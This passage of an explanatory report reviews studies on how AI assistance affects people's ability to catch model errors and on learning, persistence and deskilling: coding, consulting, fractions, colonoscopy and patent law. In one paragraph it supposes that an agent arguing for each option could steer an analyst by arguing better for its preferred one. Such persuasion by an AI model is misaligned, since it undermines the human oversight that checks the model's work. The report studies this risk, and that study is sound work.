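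| Sonnet's own answer | Questions | People right without help | People right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

People gained 48 correct answers and lost 56, which nearly cancel out if only the number of correct answers matters. But the 48 gains don't help someone who employs people to catch the model's errors, because the model already had those questions right. The 56 losses are model errors that people would have corrected on their own, and they make up 44% of those corrections.

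The loss also limits the gain from combining people and AI. If someone could always tell which of the two was right, combining Sonnet with unassisted people would give 78.0% accuracy. Combining it with assisted people would give about 72.4%, because assisted people share more of Sonnet's mistakes.

The participants answered the questions themselves, and the study compares their answers with one that Sonnet gave separately, which they hadn't necessarily seen. This doesn't quite measure whether people catch errors. The researchers also collected data for the conditions in separate rounds and can't establish that they assigned participants at random, so the study is weaker evidence about cause than Anthropic's trial.

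A second kind of help produced a similar pattern. Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, and people edited those answers and did the rest. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong by itself fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one dataset, Gemini had filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

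Some of the loss may have come from the assistant's help replacing web searches. On 300 factual questions, people who saw Sonnet's candidates were 26.3 points less accurate than people working alone. The assistant couldn't search the web, and at least some of the people working alone may have looked the answers up. Without those 300 questions, the candidates would have raised overall accuracy by about 1.3 points. On detailed plans that were unsafe, however, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%, so people missed nearly twice as many of the unsafe plans.

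Showing people alternatives did little to protect them from a wrong top choice. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in one dataset and 16% in another. Picking at random from the three candidates would have been right a third of the time. The model's reasons for its wrong answers may have been more convincing than its reasons for the right one. An agent that argues for each option could influence an analyst in the same way, by arguing better for the option it prefers.

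In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made errors that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed these errors were often highly confident in the agent's work. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of an error but misread it.

Shi and colleagues think showing people evidence without an answer may work better, and cite earlier research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its answer. For the farming cooperative, the agent would calculate the effect under both measures and not reveal its preference until the analyst had chosen. Herdagdelen and colleagues could test this with the same coin flips.

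## What happens to skill when the agent does the work

The analysts in Anthropic's trial had learned causal inference before they worked with the agent. People who delegate from the start may never develop the skill they delegate. If the library's agent writes every report for a year, the new colleague might never learn to explain visitor figures, and the librarian, who already knows how, might get worse at it. On a day when the agent is down, either of them might give up on a difficult paragraph sooner than she once would have.

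These three effects need different tests. To show that AI keeps people from learning, researchers have to give it to some beginners and not others, then test everyone without it. To show that people lose a skill, researchers have to start with people who have it and follow them long enough for it to fade. They can measure persistence by whether people keep trying, even if they get the answer wrong.

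### Learning an unfamiliar programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well 52 programmers learned Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All used Python every week, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution on request. Afterward, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI.

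Anthropic, which hosted the research, reports that people with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and people without it averaged 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. A gap of either size would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). People with the assistant took about two minutes less, a difference that could easily be chance, although four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

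The gap was widest on debugging questions. The typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had it. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing these errors themselves. That is plausible, because some of the errors came from misusing Trio concepts that the quiz covered.

In two early pilots, about 35% and 25% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway, so the researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

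Nobody in the trial had used Trio before, so the result covers only learning, not the loss of existing skill. Participants also took the quiz within minutes of the tasks, and the gap could have closed or widened by the following week.

### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the people with the assistant into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
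|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The four people who delegated everything finished fastest and averaged 39%. Five others also had the assistant write code but asked it to explain. They took four and a half minutes longer and averaged 75%, higher than the average for people who had no assistant.

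The groups had two to seven people each, and participants chose their own way of working, so we can't conclude that a few minutes of questions undo the harm. Someone who already understands this style of programming can ask better questions, and would probably score higher on the quiz whatever they asked. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't show that the patterns caused the scores.

Experiments that assign people a way of working provide better evidence. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reviews six that randomly assigned learners to different ways of using the same AI tool, for example with a tutoring prompt that withheld answers. In four, steering learners away from having AI do the work raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average). The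 other two found no clear gain. So asking for explanations probably helps, but by less than the gap between 39% and 75% suggests.

A record of who wrote what would not show this difference. The two people who averaged 86% let the assistant write their code, much as the full delegators did, and differed mainly in the questions they asked afterwards. Nine other people retyped the assistant's code. Under the counting rule in the advertisement experiment, that code would count as theirs because they entered it one character at a time, but they did about as well on the quiz as the nine who pasted it.

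### Consultants who did better work without knowing more

The trial at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) also tested people on work they didn't know how to do, and those with ChatGPT did it much better. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, a newer version of the paper by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports that 573 consultants began the trial. After the tasks, the consultants answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, such as the chance of getting heads three times in a row, and there was no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better on them.

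The trial shows that much better work was a poor sign of greater knowledge. The ChatGPT group may still have learned something. The other consultants also had training and attempted the same kinds of tasks, so both groups may have learned about the same amount. Five questions may also be too few to detect a modest difference in either direction.

The programmers with an assistant ended up knowing less than their comparison group, while the consultants with ChatGPT ended up knowing about as much as theirs. The consultants without ChatGPT may have known too little to learn much from struggling with the tasks. In the coding task, they scored 63 percentage points below the data scientists on average. The programmers already knew Python, so they could work out what their errors meant.

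Wiles and colleagues ran the trial in late March and early April 2024 with GPT-4, in a version BCG calls Enterprise ChatGPT-4 with Advanced Data Analysis. GPT-4 couldn't solve the tasks alone, so the consultants had to contribute something. A current agent could probably do much more of this work unaided, and people would then have less reason to engage with the work.

### Taking the assistant away

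Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured both persistence and performance in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. After 11 or 12 fraction problems or five reading problems, the assistant disappeared without warning. Everyone then got three more problems without help and could skip any of them.

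| Last three problems | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could meet that requirement by copying answers. Together with an attention check, it removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the group without AI lost many of its weakest members. The second experiment fixed this by screening people before anyone had help. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

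Some of the lower scores may come from people giving up rather than being unable to do the problems. If people could have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for about half the gap in each experiment. The rest could reflect less care or less practice, since those without AI had just worked through similar problems themselves.

In the second experiment, people also reported how they had used the assistant.

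| Use of the assistant | People | Solved afterward | Skipped afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had it | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who never had the assistant, and those who took answers did clearly worse. But the 37 people who ignored the assistant (third row) had a solve rate 12 percentage points higher than the 277 who never had it, even though both groups worked without help. Ignoring the assistant can't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Those who took answers could likewise have scored low partly because they were less able or less motivated. A pretest found no significant differences between the groups, but it had only three easy problems.

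These experiments show that people can do worse and, less consistently, give up more often in the minutes after they lose an assistant. They provide little evidence about losing a skill, because people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. Participants also received the same pay however many problems they solved, so they lost no money by skipping some. It is harder to skip part of a task at work, such as the March paragraph of a librarian's report due on Friday.

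### When people learned more with AI

In their own experiment, by contrast, Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI improved learning. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test without AI straight afterward, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They also wrote somewhat better essays without AI that week, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.083).

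Students who had AI write for them seem to have gained less. Graders rated their first essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later were no better than anyone else's. This evidence is weak because the group had only about seven students, 9% of those who used AI, and they chose for themselves how to use it.

The instructions may explain why the students learned more and the programmers learned less. Shen and Tamkin paid the programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to keep working once the code ran. Contractor and Reyes told the students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly for performance. With AI, the students spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching.

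*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* offers weaker evidence that people learn from working with AI. In this 2026 experiment, some of the gains from AI carried over to an unassisted exercise immediately afterward, with no sign of harm. But the exercise didn't require people to apply the same skills to a new task, so the gains may not reflect learning.

The largest longer-term study suggests that using AI harms learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that follows 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. Contractor and Reyes add that the losses were concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest. AI users did as well in exams as other students if they spent as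 long on their homework.

That fits the idea that AI does harm when people use it to stop working sooner. But these students chose whether to use AI. A student who is losing interest in school might start rushing her homework with AI and also do worse in exams, even if AI has no effect on what she learns.

### Losing a skill people already have

The most direct evidence about skill loss comes from studies of doctors looking for growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. The AI marks possible growths on a screen, while the doctor still steers the instrument and decides what to remove. It takes over much less of the job than an agent that writes a whole report.

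The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The drop may reflect lost skill, but the study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain it.

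A longer study in Norway found no such drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

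| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A moderate loss of skill is possible, but one as large as the six-point fall in Poland looks unlikely. The comparison is rough because the two studies count different kinds of growth.

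After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found practically no change among inexperienced doctors from the first phase to the last. But these doctors' last colonoscopies came about 17 months after their first on average, and we would expect people in training to improve over that time. Without similar doctors who never used AI, the study can't show whether AI held them back.

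### Whether the missing skills matter

Some of these skills may not be worth keeping. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn less about code they delegate, but points out that employers pay engineers to deliver working software, not to learn. Shen and Tamkin partly agree. They left code writing out of their quiz and expect remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI tools spread. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a calculator can do fractions, but argue that children need fractions to learn algebra.

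None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether people later needed what they hadn't learned. That depends largely on who checks the agent's work. In the cost inequality, skill affects both d, the chance of catching a flaw, and T, the time to do the work by hand. Suppose that after a year of delegating, the librarian catches half of the flaws instead of nine in ten, and would need 40 minutes instead of 30 to write the paragraph herself.

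| | Before | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average total for delegating (minutes) | 14.3 | 27.5 |
| Writing it by hand (minutes) | 30 | 40 |
| Paragraphs that keep a flaw | 3 in 100 | 15 in 100 |

Delegating is still the better choice by the inequality, but each paragraph now takes her almost twice as long as it did, and the board sees five times as many flaws. An agent that made fewer errors could prevent this. If p fell from 0.3 to 0.05, for instance, her total after a year would be about 11 minutes, less than before she lost any skill.

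Another argument is that delegation leaves time to learn other things. Goedecke imagines a programmer who learns 75% as much from each task but finishes twice as many, so she learns 1.5 times as much overall. At 75% per task, she would learn more overall as long as she finished over a third more tasks in the same time.

The coding trial gives a rough estimate of that trade. Full delegators scored 58% as high on the quiz as people without the assistant and worked about 1.3 times as fast, so they learned about three-quarters as much per hour. To learn as much per hour, they would have had to work 1.7 times as fast. This estimate rests on four people and assumes the whole quiz score reflects what they learned that day. Goedecke notes that GPT-4o was already dated and that people who retyped code hid some of the speed gain. Current agents may well make people more than 1.7 times as fast, but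 a programmer who reads none of the code won't learn ten times as much from ten delegated tasks as from one.

Specifying and reviewing work are skills too, and people may be getting more practice at them. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* reports on a 2026 survey in which 95 software engineers answered questions twice, six months apart. They described their work as shifting modestly toward verification. The survey recorded where they thought their effort went, but didn't test whether they got better at verification.

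Reviewing agents' work may not be enough to make someone a good reviewer. The programmers with an assistant fell furthest behind in debugging, which is a large part of reviewing code. Using ChatGPT left the consultants worse at judging its limits. Specifying a task also seems to draw on knowledge of the subject, since the Claude Code users who knew most about a task got the agent to do more with each prompt. If people gain that knowledge mainly by doing the work, delegating it early could leave them worse at delegating later.

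*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* argues that none of the existing studies can replace a delayed test of whether people can still check work. A trial with patent lawyers could come close. In the trial, listed in the AEA RCT Registry as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, junior and expert lawyers write new drafts and critique existing ones, with and without AI, and repeat both tasks after three months. Contractor and Reyes report results from what is probably the same project, by Autor and colleagues: senior lawyers wrote better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers did not.
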